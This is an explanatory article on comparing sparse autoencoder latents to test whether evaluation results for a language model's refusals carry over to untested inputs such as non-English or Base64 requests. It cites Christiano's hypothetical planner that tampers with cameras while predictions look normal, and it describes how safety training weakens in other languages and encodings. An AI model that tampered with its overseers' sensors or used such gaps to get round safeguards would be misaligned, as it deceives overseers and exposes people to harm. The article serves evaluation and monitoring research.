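# Comparing sparse autoencoder features to test whether a language model processes two inputs the same way

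## Sparse autoencoders and the question of shared processing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a short list of active units from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs, mostly use SAEs to study what a model represents as it processes a text. They can also compare the lists for different texts. If an untested prompt activates much the same units as prompts from an earlier evaluation, one might argue that the model processes the new prompt the same way and that the evaluation results apply to it too.

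The argument is useful because an evaluation covers only a small part of the inputs a deployed model will receive. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and many of the standard tests of refusal are in English. Users also send harmful requests in other languages, where a model can comply far more often. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, gave harmful requests in five languages to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2024. The model complied with 4.9% of them in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

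The gap between English and other languages is often much smaller. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. In every language the rate of acceptable responses stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English rate. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards) was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable responses only about half the time. On privacy, English did worse than other languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside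 English, particularly in languages with little training data. That is a fair rule of thumb, but Japanese is a widely used language, and the rule would not have predicted the privacy result.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) examined models' internal representations of refusal and found that they are much the same across the languages in which safety training has worked. Outside English, however, the models often separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly. A model may therefore have the same mechanism for refusing in two languages but fail to use it in one of them.

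Good results on tested inputs do not guarantee good results on different ones. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel is always red. The network may have learned to recognize cats, or it may have learned a rule that gives the right answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit every training image, so accuracy on those images does not show which one the network learned. But the second rule needs some internal signal for the pixel's color, and a person who could read the network's internal state might notice that signal change on the first image with a yellow pixel.

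### The usual reasons

The idea of checking whether an output arises for the usual reasons comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. A planner that looks for actions with good predicted footage could choose actions that tamper with the cameras. The predicted images would look fine, even though the model would in some sense "know" about the tampering.

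The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 essay by Paul Christiano, proposes a way to catch such cases. Suppose a model predicts the images from cameras that film a diamond in a vault. Researchers first collect situations in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault, and use the model's weights to explain why the model predicts those images. This explanation is the normal reason. When the model predicts a visible diamond for a new input, they test whether the explanation still applies. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the images stay the same but have a different cause.

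Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while Christiano's version looks for inputs that the model processes unusually. A model may process a strange input normally or an innocuous one abnormally. For example, a harmful request in Tajik is a strange input for a model trained on little Tajik, but the model may or may not process it unusually. Christiano also lists cases from language models in which one output has two possible causes. A character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the information or because it represents the character as ignorant.

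ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" at the time, and much of its research was aimed at finding one. Other researchers have tried simpler substitutes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors that use a model's internal activity to flag inputs unlike those in a trusted set, and reports that they discriminate well on some tasks. Comparing lists of active SAE units is a similar substitute. It requires only a record of which units respond to each input, not a theory of explanation, so it is weaker evidence.

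### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention sub-layer moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector they received. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes it as the "main thoroughfare for information flow" in the architecture. The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, in the residual stream or elsewhere.

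Comparing two inputs neuron by neuron does not work well, because a single neuron (one unit of the MLP) can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Two prompts that both activate this neuron may have nothing else in common.

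The leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, loosely, a concept or property that the model represents, and researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was present only rarely, the network stored additional features, in directions that were no longer at right angles.

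A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a very large number of almost orthogonal directions, so each neuron responds slightly to many features. Because the directions are only almost orthogonal, one active feature looks like slight activity in several others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, since few of them are active at the same time.

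### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the right account, an activation vector is approximately a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by some amount, and the task is to find the directions and the amounts. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for this, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently did the same in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

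An SAE takes in an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives $M$ numbers, where $M$ is much larger than $n$. A nonlinearity $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero. Finally the decoder uses the numbers that remain to build an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original vector:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

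Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and the corresponding entry of $f(x)$ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimize a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{S(f(x))}_{\text{sparsity}}$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the original vector and the approximation. The sparsity term grows with the number or the size of the non-zero entries. The coefficient $\lambda$ weights sparsity against reconstruction accuracy, so a higher value gives fewer active units and less accurate reconstructions. Training the SAE uses only recorded activations and does not change the language model. The reconstruction error is the difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

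Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues focused on one with 4,096 units for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million units on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) presents a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. Its residual-stream dictionaries have between about 16,000 and one million units and were trained with a target of about 10 to 150 active units per token. Some units never or almost never activate, so a dictionary's nominal size can be misleading. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units could be dead in this way without countermeasures, and that 7% were dead in their largest dictionary when they used countermeasures.

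Three kinds of SAE are common, and they differ mainly in the nonlinearity.

- A ReLU SAE, the original design, sets negative values to zero, keeps every positive value, and penalizes the sum of the values it keeps (the L1 norm).
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity term in the loss.
- A JumpReLU SAE has a learned threshold for each unit, sets values below the threshold to zero, and penalizes the number of active units directly (the L0 norm).

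Suppose the encoder produces the values 1.3, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.4 for four units. A ReLU SAE leaves three units active. A JumpReLU SAE with all thresholds at 0.5 leaves two, and so does a TopK SAE with $k = 2$. On another input, the second value is 0.2 and the others are the same. The ReLU SAE still has three active units and the TopK SAE still has two, but the JumpReLU SAE has only one.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), which introduced the JumpReLU design, points out that the encoder's output for a unit can be low but still positive when the corresponding feature is absent. A ReLU SAE then counts the unit as active, so two inputs can appear to share a feature that neither contains. TopK has a different drawback. It fixes the number of active units, so a unit can become active only if another becomes inactive, even when the input has gained a property and lost none.

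Neither term of the loss rewards units that correspond to anything the model uses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that better scores on the standard proxies, such as reconstruction at a given sparsity, did not reliably bring better practical performance. It also notes that an infinitely large dictionary with one active unit per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly and still reveal nothing about the model. Such a dictionary would also be useless for comparing inputs, because almost every activation would have its own unit and hardly any two inputs would share one.

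### Features, latents and active sets

The word "feature" has two meanings in the literature. Bricken and colleagues use it for the directions that an SAE learns. Elhage and colleagues use it for the properties that a network represents, and they consider three working definitions without committing to any. More recent papers often separate the two meanings. McDougall and colleagues call the SAE's learned directions "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts in the model itself. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) does the same. A latent may capture a feature well, partly or not at all, so two inputs can share a feature without sharing a latent, or the reverse.

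A latent is active on an input if its entry in $f(x)$ is greater than zero. The active set is the set of all such latents:

$$A(x) = \{\, i : f_i(x) > 0 \,\}$$

Bolik and colleagues call this set a signature. For an input with several tokens, they take the union of the tokens' sets. An active set is well defined only if the layer and token positions are stated, because the latents active at the last token of a request may be quite different from those active at its first word. The set also leaves out the size of each activation, so a latent barely above zero counts as much as the strongest one.

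Shared processing means that the model produces its outputs on two inputs by the same internal computation. This is a stronger claim than equal behavior. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English because it detects the danger, but fail to help with one in Tajik because it cannot interpret the request. A tester could score both responses as safe, but the second would not show that the model would refuse a clearer request in Tajik. Shared processing is also a stronger claim than equal active sets, because an active set records only which latents are active at one point in the network, while the computation includes what later layers do with the activations.

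There is some evidence that active sets reflect whether an input is unfamiliar. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that as the share of words with typos in a text rises, spurious concepts begin to activate in layer 6 of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. This could happen because the model processes the text incorrectly, or because the SAE's training data contained little text of this kind. The active set alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

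To compare two inputs carefully, the evaluator first decides which features have to match for the behavior in question, then computes the overlap between the active sets and compares it with a baseline, since some latents activate on a large share of all text. The evaluator also has to consider errors that the dictionary introduces. The same content can activate different latents when a broad latent splits into narrower ones, or when it fails to activate because a more specific latent has absorbed its role. The reconstruction error may also contain something that affects the output. The next step is to repeat the comparison with other dictionaries, because even a different random seed gives a different set of latents. Finally, the evaluator tests whether high overlap predicts the same behavior on inputs where the behavior can be observed.

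## Deciding which features have to match

### The argument in steps

The claim that a test result carries over to a new input rests on six premises:

1. The model's responses to the tested inputs were acceptable.
2. The new input activates mostly the same latents as the tested inputs.
3. The latents capture the features that the model uses to produce its response.
4. The latents that differ between the inputs do not affect the behavior in question.
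5. The features that do affect the behavior occurred in the same combination during testing.
6. Whether a response is acceptable depends on those same features.

If all six hold, the model's response to the new input should also be acceptable. An evaluator can check the first two by grading responses and running the SAE. The third depends on the quality of the dictionary. The other three are easy to overlook because an overlap score gives every latent the same weight and contains no information about combinations or the right response.

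The sixth premise can fail even when the model processes two inputs identically. Suppose a user asks for help getting into their own email account, and the model acceptably helps. Another user asks for help getting into a former partner's account. If the model does not represent whose account it is, the active sets may match almost perfectly and the model will help again, even though it should refuse.

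### When a rule carries over

Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem that makes these premises precise in a simplified setting. Each input is a list of $n$ features. A correct rule $t$ gives the right label for every input, and a learned rule $h$ gives a trained classifier's label. Each rule depends on at most $k$ of the $n$ features. Let $A$ be the set of features that either rule uses, so $A$ contains at most $2k$ features.

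The theorem requires a number of training examples $m$ that satisfies

$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error rate, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the rules on $k$ features are. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. The term $k \log n$ appears because we don't know in advance which $k$ features matter. Going from 16,000 features to one million raises this term by only about 40%.

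If that many examples are drawn independently, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule that uses at most $k$ features and labels all the examples correctly has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ on the training distribution. The same bound holds on any new distribution in which the features in $A$ have the same joint distribution as in training, however much the other features differ. This is because whether $h$ and $t$ disagree on an input depends only on the features in $A$, so the two rules disagree equally often on both distributions.

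$A$ has to include the features that the learned rule uses, not just those of the correct rule. In the red pixel example, the correct rule is $x_1$ (cat or dog), and the feature $x_2$ (the pixel's color) was 0 on every training example. The learned rule could be $x_1 \oplus x_2$ (exclusive or), which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. This rule makes no mistakes in training, since $x_1 \oplus 0 = x_1$. If $x_2$ is always 1 on the new inputs, the learned rule is wrong every time, even though $x_1$ has the same distribution as before.

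Exact agreement between distributions is rare, so Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for partial agreement. It requires that any combination of the features in $A$ found in at least a share $\epsilon$ of new inputs was at least $r$ times as common in training, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. For example, if $r$ is 0.1, a combination found in 20% of new inputs must have appeared in at least 2% of training examples. The required number of examples grows by a factor of slightly more than $1/r$. If a common combination never appeared in training, $r$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

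Another version replaces individual features with directions. A rule that depends only on a weighted sum of hundreds of coordinates is not sparse in those coordinates, but it uses only one direction. Aaronson and colleagues therefore consider rules of the form $h(x) = g(Wx)$, where $W$ is a matrix with $k$ rows. The set $A$ becomes the subspace spanned by the rows of both rules' matrices, and the projections of old and new inputs onto this subspace must have the same distribution. This version suits neural networks better, because a network's features need not line up with its neurons. It also does not depend on finding one particular set of latents, since different dictionaries may agree on a subspace even when their latents differ. However, it needs more data. For a broad class of rules that includes ReLU networks, the bound on the VC dimension grows in proportion to $n$ instead of $\log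 n$.

The theorem also covers cases where no rule is perfect. When the features in $A$ match, the error on new inputs is at most $\text{opt} + \lambda + \epsilon$, where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves in training, and $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single rule achieves on old and new inputs. In the example of the two email accounts, the model represents the same features in both cases, but the right responses differ. No rule based on those features can be right in both, so $\lambda$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

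### From input features to latents

The theorem concerns classifiers that learn from labeled examples, and it takes the list of features as given. Aaronson and colleagues do not extend it to the latents of a language model.

One part of the problem becomes easier. An evaluator has a single finished model, so there is no need to pay for a search over many possible rules. If the model makes no errors on 300 inputs drawn at random from some distribution, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 1%. By the same reasoning as in the theorem, that error rate carries over to any distribution in which the features in $A$ match. But the extension needs several assumptions of its own:

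- The model's response depends on the input only through the latents being compared. In practice, the reconstruction error, other layers and other token positions can also affect it.
- The behavior depends on only a few latents. This is plausible for a choice between refusing and answering, and much less so for the content of a long answer.
- A latent has the same meaning on new inputs as on tested ones.
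- The latents capture everything that determines whether a response is acceptable.
- The tested inputs are a random sample. Most safety benchmarks are collections that people put together by hand, and testers who look for failures choose their prompts deliberately.
- The new inputs form a distribution. The theorem limits an error rate across many inputs and guarantees nothing about one particular prompt.
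- The strengths of the activations match, and not just which latents are active.

There is direct evidence against taking the assumption about meaning for granted. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that SAE training rewards only reconstruction, which does not explicitly guarantee how latents behave outside the training distribution. A latent may stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs that lack its concept and still detect only part of the concept when it is present. The paper also compared ways of recognizing classes in Imagenette, a small image dataset. A linear classifier on the original activations reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.998, while the best combinations of latents reached 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The comparison is not quite fair because the classifier had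 more help from labels, but a gap this large suggests that latents can miss information that a linear classifier can read from the activations.

These assumptions are so strong that the theorem guarantees nothing about a real language model, but it can still help an evaluator decide what to compare.

### Why total overlap can mislead

The usual score for comparing two sets of active latents is the Jaccard overlap, the number of latents active on both inputs divided by the number active on either. If a tested input and a new input each activate 100 latents and share 99, their overlap is 99/101, or 98%. But if the one latent active only on the new input has the role of $x_2$ in the example above, the model may still do the opposite of what it did in testing.

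Low overlap can be harmless. Suppose an English request and its translation each activate 100 latents and share 40 of them, so the overlap is 40 out of 160 distinct latents, or 25%. The other latents might respond to spelling, grammar and the language itself. If the 40 shared latents include all those that affect whether the model refuses, and they are equally active on both inputs, then the English result also holds for the translation.

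Coverage (the share of an input's active latents that testing has already activated) also doesn't measure whether those latents were active together during testing. Suppose an evaluation contains harmful requests in plain English and harmless requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits, and the new input is a harmful request in Base64. Every latent it activates may have been active on some tested input, so its coverage could be 100%. But a model that refuses harmful requests only when they are in plain English would pass every test and still comply with the new request.

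Sometimes a combination appears as a new latent because the model represents "harmful request in code" in its own direction. The model does not have to do this, and it may combine the two features only in a layer after the one the evaluator examines.

Aaronson and colleagues faced the same limitation in their own experiment. They trained classifiers on census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on data from Texas. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 100 of the 711 available columns of data, and fell to 77.3% with about 700. Accuracy on held-out Californian data was about 87.6% in both cases. The classifiers with more columns relied on features whose distributions differed more between the states. But Aaronson and colleagues compared each feature separately, and they note that this does not verify the theorem's condition,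 which concerns the features jointly.

Evaluators have a practical reason to compare only the latents that matter. Checking every on-off combination is impossible for a whole active set, since even 20 latents have more than a million. Five latents have 32, which an evaluation could cover.

### Active and influential latents

Many active latents have little effect on the model's output. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Beyond Input Activations* using SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. They used Gemma 2 9B Instruct with an SAE at layer 9 and kept only the questions the model answered correctly. For each question, they estimated how much each latent contributed to the answer, set some of the contributing latents to zero, and let the model answer again.

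| Latents set to zero | Exact answers, ranked by influence | Exact answers, ranked by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 80.5% | 94.8% |
| Top 10 | 51.2% | 91.8% |
| Top half | 30.6% | 53.4% |
| Bottom half | 98.2% | 98.4% |

The less influential half of the latents hardly mattered. Ranking latents by activation strength worked equally well for finding those that could be ignored, but was much worse for finding the few most important ones. If two inputs share only the less influential half of their latents, their total overlap could be substantial even though the model processes them quite differently.

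*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, gives an example in which the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento" responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These concepts are sensible intermediate steps, but several of the latents were not especially active. On this prompt, the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active and the California latent the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. The study describes this example as somewhat cherry-picked.

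Which latents matter also depends on the question. When the prompt instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had large effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents did not. An evaluator therefore cannot use one list of important latents for all of a model's behaviors.

The distinction between active and influential units also matters for comparisons across languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. This related network learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers from sparse units, which, like an SAE's latents, often correspond to recognizable concepts. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active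 units affect each other and the output, and then pruned the units and connections that contributed little.

In the graphs, 27 units appeared to be common to all languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 of those 20 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other 10 were pruned in at least one language because they had too little influence. The researchers had already picked out the 27 units as multilingual, so 20 out of 27 is not a typical overlap rate.

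There is good evidence that the shared units do the same job in all three languages. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "antonym" units in each language with "synonym" units taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the right language every time, although the substituted units had to be about four times as strong as normal before they took effect. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the differences between the graphs that the model finds opposites in three different ways. Some of the difference could come from units close to the pruning threshold. Some appears to be real, because the units that promote "large" often had stronger direct effects on the output in English than in other languages.

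The graphs are also incomplete because they treat the model's attention patterns as fixed. The antonym units affect the output partly by changing where the model attends, so the graphs miss some of their effect. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Choosing latents by label

The easiest way to pick the relevant latents is to read their labels. Researchers usually get labels by collecting the texts on which a latent is most active and asking a language model to summarize what the texts have in common. To study refusals, an evaluator could search the labels for terms such as "dangerous request" or "refusal". *Scaling Monosemanticity* found such labels very helpful for searching a dictionary with millions of latents.

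But a label describes when a latent activates, not how it affects the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured both for latents in Gemma 2. Each latent is most closely associated with certain tokens in the model's vocabulary. Its input score is high if these are also the tokens that activate it, and its output score is high if amplifying it makes the model more likely to write them. Few latents scored high on both.

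One latent at layer 8 activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it did not make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". In the first half of the model's layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The reverse was true in the last third, and both scores were low in the middle layers. High overlap at an early layer may therefore mainly show that two texts contain similar words, while high overlap at a late layer may mainly show that the model is about to write similar words.

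Many latents may not have a useful label. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to check whether each latent promotes a coherent group of tokens, such as different forms of "freeze". On average, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models met their criteria. Removing one of these latents changed the score of its associated token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, versus 0.02 to 0.13 for comparable latents that did not meet the criteria.

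The remaining latents may still matter. Liu and Deng also looked for latents that influence where the next layer attends, and confirmed the effect by removing them. In most layers of the Gemma models, latents without a clear token meaning were more involved in attention than those with one. An evaluator who compares only latents with clear labels would miss many that influence which parts of a prompt the model uses.

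Some evidence suggests that the most important latents are slightly harder to label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that the most dominant quarter of latents passed its test for responding to a single concept 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the others. That difference is consistent but too small to matter much in practice. Labels based on English examples may not hold in other languages, which is a more serious concern for multilingual evaluations.

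### Choosing latents by contrast

An evaluator can avoid labels by comparing two sets of inputs, one with the property of interest and one without, and choosing the latents whose activity differs most between the two. *Scaling Monosemanticity* often kept only latents that were active on every prompt about a concept and inactive on a set of contrasting prompts. This removed many latents for punctuation, syntax and other irrelevant details.

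The risk is that the two sets differ in more than one way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined latents that appear to represent reasoning. The study compared ordinary web text with worked-out reasoning from two datasets, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, covering six open-weight models, it selected the 100 latents with the largest standardized difference in activation. These latents separated the two kinds of text, with average differences of about 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations.

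To find out what the latents were responding to, Ma and colleagues identified the words and short phrases that activated each one most strongly. They then inserted a few of these into the web text, which still contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, depending on the combination. That range includes weak effects and reflects the most effective of several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, between 23% and 66% of latents showed a large effect (at least 0.8 standard deviations).

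Ma and colleagues put the latents that did not respond to inserted words through a harder test. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activated a latent and had it generate a hypothesis about what the latent detects. Gemini then wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate the latent and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. The researchers checked these predictions by running the texts through the original model, for up to ten rounds per latent. None of the 248 latents tested qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

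Ma and colleagues suggest an explanation that would apply to other abstract concepts. Reasoning often comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", but the reasoning itself varies greatly in wording and structure. In an activation vector, the cue might be one large value in a single direction, while the variable part is spread thinly over many directions. A sparsity penalty removes small values more readily than large ones, so an SAE tends to keep the cue and lose the variable part. In their simplified mathematical model, the amount of the variable part that survives falls exponentially with the number of directions it occupies.

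The study is a strong reason not to trust contrast alone. Two prompts could share most of their "reasoning" latents because both contain "Let's break down", and paraphrasing one of them could remove the overlap without changing the reasoning. The result does not show that the models cannot reason or that they have no internal representation of reasoning. To count, a single latent had to activate on reasoning, not just on its typical phrases, and remain stable under paraphrase. Reasoning could instead be spread across many latents, and Ma and colleagues say that their tests do not rule this out.

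Refusal has the same problem. Harmful and harmless prompts tend to use different words, so a contrast between them could select latents for words like "kill". A better contrast includes harmless prompts that use the same words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and harmful prompts without those words. Even then, the highest-scoring latents may not drive the behavior. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that choosing latents only by the highest statistical scores was not the best way to change a model's behavior.

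### Choosing latents by effect

The most direct method is to measure what happens to the output without a latent. In ablation, a researcher sets one latent to zero and runs the rest of the model again. Let $y$ be a number that summarizes the behavior, such as the difference between the scores of a next token that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The effect of latent $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = y - y_{\,f_i = 0}$$

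This requires a separate run for every active latent. Attribution estimates all the effects at once from the slope of $y$:

$$\Delta_i \approx f_i \,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

The estimate multiplies the latent's activation by how quickly the output changes with it, so a strongly active latent gets a low score if the output is insensitive to it. In the Kobe Bryant example, eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effect. Across the case studies in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the two measures had a correlation of 0.8. A sensible approach is to shortlist latents by attribution and then check them by ablation.

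The choice of $y$ affects which latents rank highest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that with some alternative answers as the baseline, the top latents were related to trivia questions or place names in general rather than to the particular answer. Ablating latents one at a time can also miss important ones. If either of two latents is enough to trigger a refusal, ablating one of them changes nothing, so both appear unimportant. An evaluator can check for this by ablating groups of related latents together.

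Large effects can also be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a few latents can dominate a ranking because they reconstruct the single direction in which the activations vary most. In GPT-2, the 50 latents that ranked highest by ablation increased prediction error by an average of 0.0966 when removed. After the researchers excluded latents aligned with that direction, the average for the new top 50 was 0.0130. An evaluator who uses the original ranking could end up comparing latents that matter for almost any text and have little to do with the behavior in question.

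Dropping rare latents from the comparison as possible noise may remove some that have a causal effect. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found that in three of the four SAE designs it examined, latents that activated rarely were more likely to have a causal effect. The relationship was reversed in TopK SAEs, which the paper attributes to how that design selects latents.

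Attribution becomes less reliable when it has to predict changes across layers. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied pairs of TopK SAEs at successive layers of small Pythia models. Setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Standard attribution graphs miss these changes because they assume that the active latents stay the same. Li's corrected method selects the active latents again after the predicted change. On one pair of SAEs, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error from predicting no change. But in a test of subject-verb agreement, the corrected values were worse than the standard ones at predicting how the model's output changed. Many of the latents that switched on or off were close to the cutoff, and their switching made the change look larger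 than it was inside the model. When two inputs activate different latents, part of the difference may likewise come from latents near the cutoff that have little effect on the output.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the same intervention can have different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one, so an evaluator should measure effects on a varied sample of the tested inputs. Selecting latents by their measured effects should make overlap a better predictor of behavior, but this needs to be tested separately.

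Measuring effects only on tested inputs misses the most dangerous case, a feature that was inactive in testing but influences the output on the new input. In the example with $x_1 \oplus x_2$, the feature $x_2$ was zero throughout testing. Ablation would set it to zero, and attribution would multiply its slope by zero, so both would give it an effect of zero. The evaluator has to repeat the measurement on the new input, where $x_2$ is active, and compare the influential latents there with those on the tested inputs. If the new input has an influential latent that was never active in testing, or an influential pair that was never active together, the evaluation does not cover that input, even if the total overlap is high. The evaluator can then write test prompts that activate that latent or pair and grade the model's responses.

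## Computing the overlap between two inputs

Once an evaluator has chosen which latents matter, the comparison itself takes six steps:

1. Run both inputs through the language model and record its activations at one or more layers.
2. Choose the token positions to compare.
3. Pass the activations at those positions through the SAE for that layer.
4. Decide which latents count as active, and keep only the relevant ones.
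5. Compute an overlap score from the two sets, with or without the activation strengths.
6. Repeat this for the other tested inputs and combine the scores.

The choices at these steps can change the result so much that an overlap of 60% means little unless the evaluator also reports them.

### Choosing layers

Each SAE belongs to one layer. Latent 500 at layer 10 and latent 500 at layer 20 are unrelated despite sharing a number, so an evaluator needs a separate score for each layer. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) computed a score for each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, using the same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian.

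Averaging the overlap across layers can hide a layer where the overlap is low. If it is 0.9 at nine layers and 0.1 at a tenth, the average is still 0.82.

Picking the layer with the highest overlap is also risky. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) compared safety-related latents across eight languages at every layer of three models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, overlap between languages was highest in the middle third of the layers, but the latents that best predicted harmful or harmless responses were mostly in the last third. A score from the middle layers would therefore have been higher but less relevant to safety.

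### Choosing token positions

The simplest choice is the last token of the prompt. Each token's activations can reflect only the text up to that point, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first token of its response from this position. Karne and Upadhyaya and Sikdar both use it. Chat prompts usually end with the same formatting token, so the two inputs usually don't differ in the token itself. However, a comparison at the last token can miss information that later layers retrieve from earlier tokens. For example, a latent that represents whose email account the user wants to open might be active only at the word "account".

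If both inputs contain the same phrase, an evaluator can compare the active sets at the end of that phrase. Mei and Ma (2026) did this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* for 27 SAEs on eight language models. They took 1,000 short prompts, such as "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater", and changed each one in six ways without altering a chosen phrase.

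| Change to the prompt | Jaccard overlap | Share of new set not in the original | Share of original set lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text added | 0.383 | 46.2% | 46.9% |
| Competing task added | 0.361 | 49.0% | 48.7% |
| Instruction on how to respond added | 0.394 | 45.3% | 45.1% |
| Label or other formatting added | 0.381 | 49.6% | 47.8% |
| Extra punctuation | 0.692 | 19.8% | 18.7% |
| Words replaced with similar ones | 0.776 | 13.3% | 13.3% |

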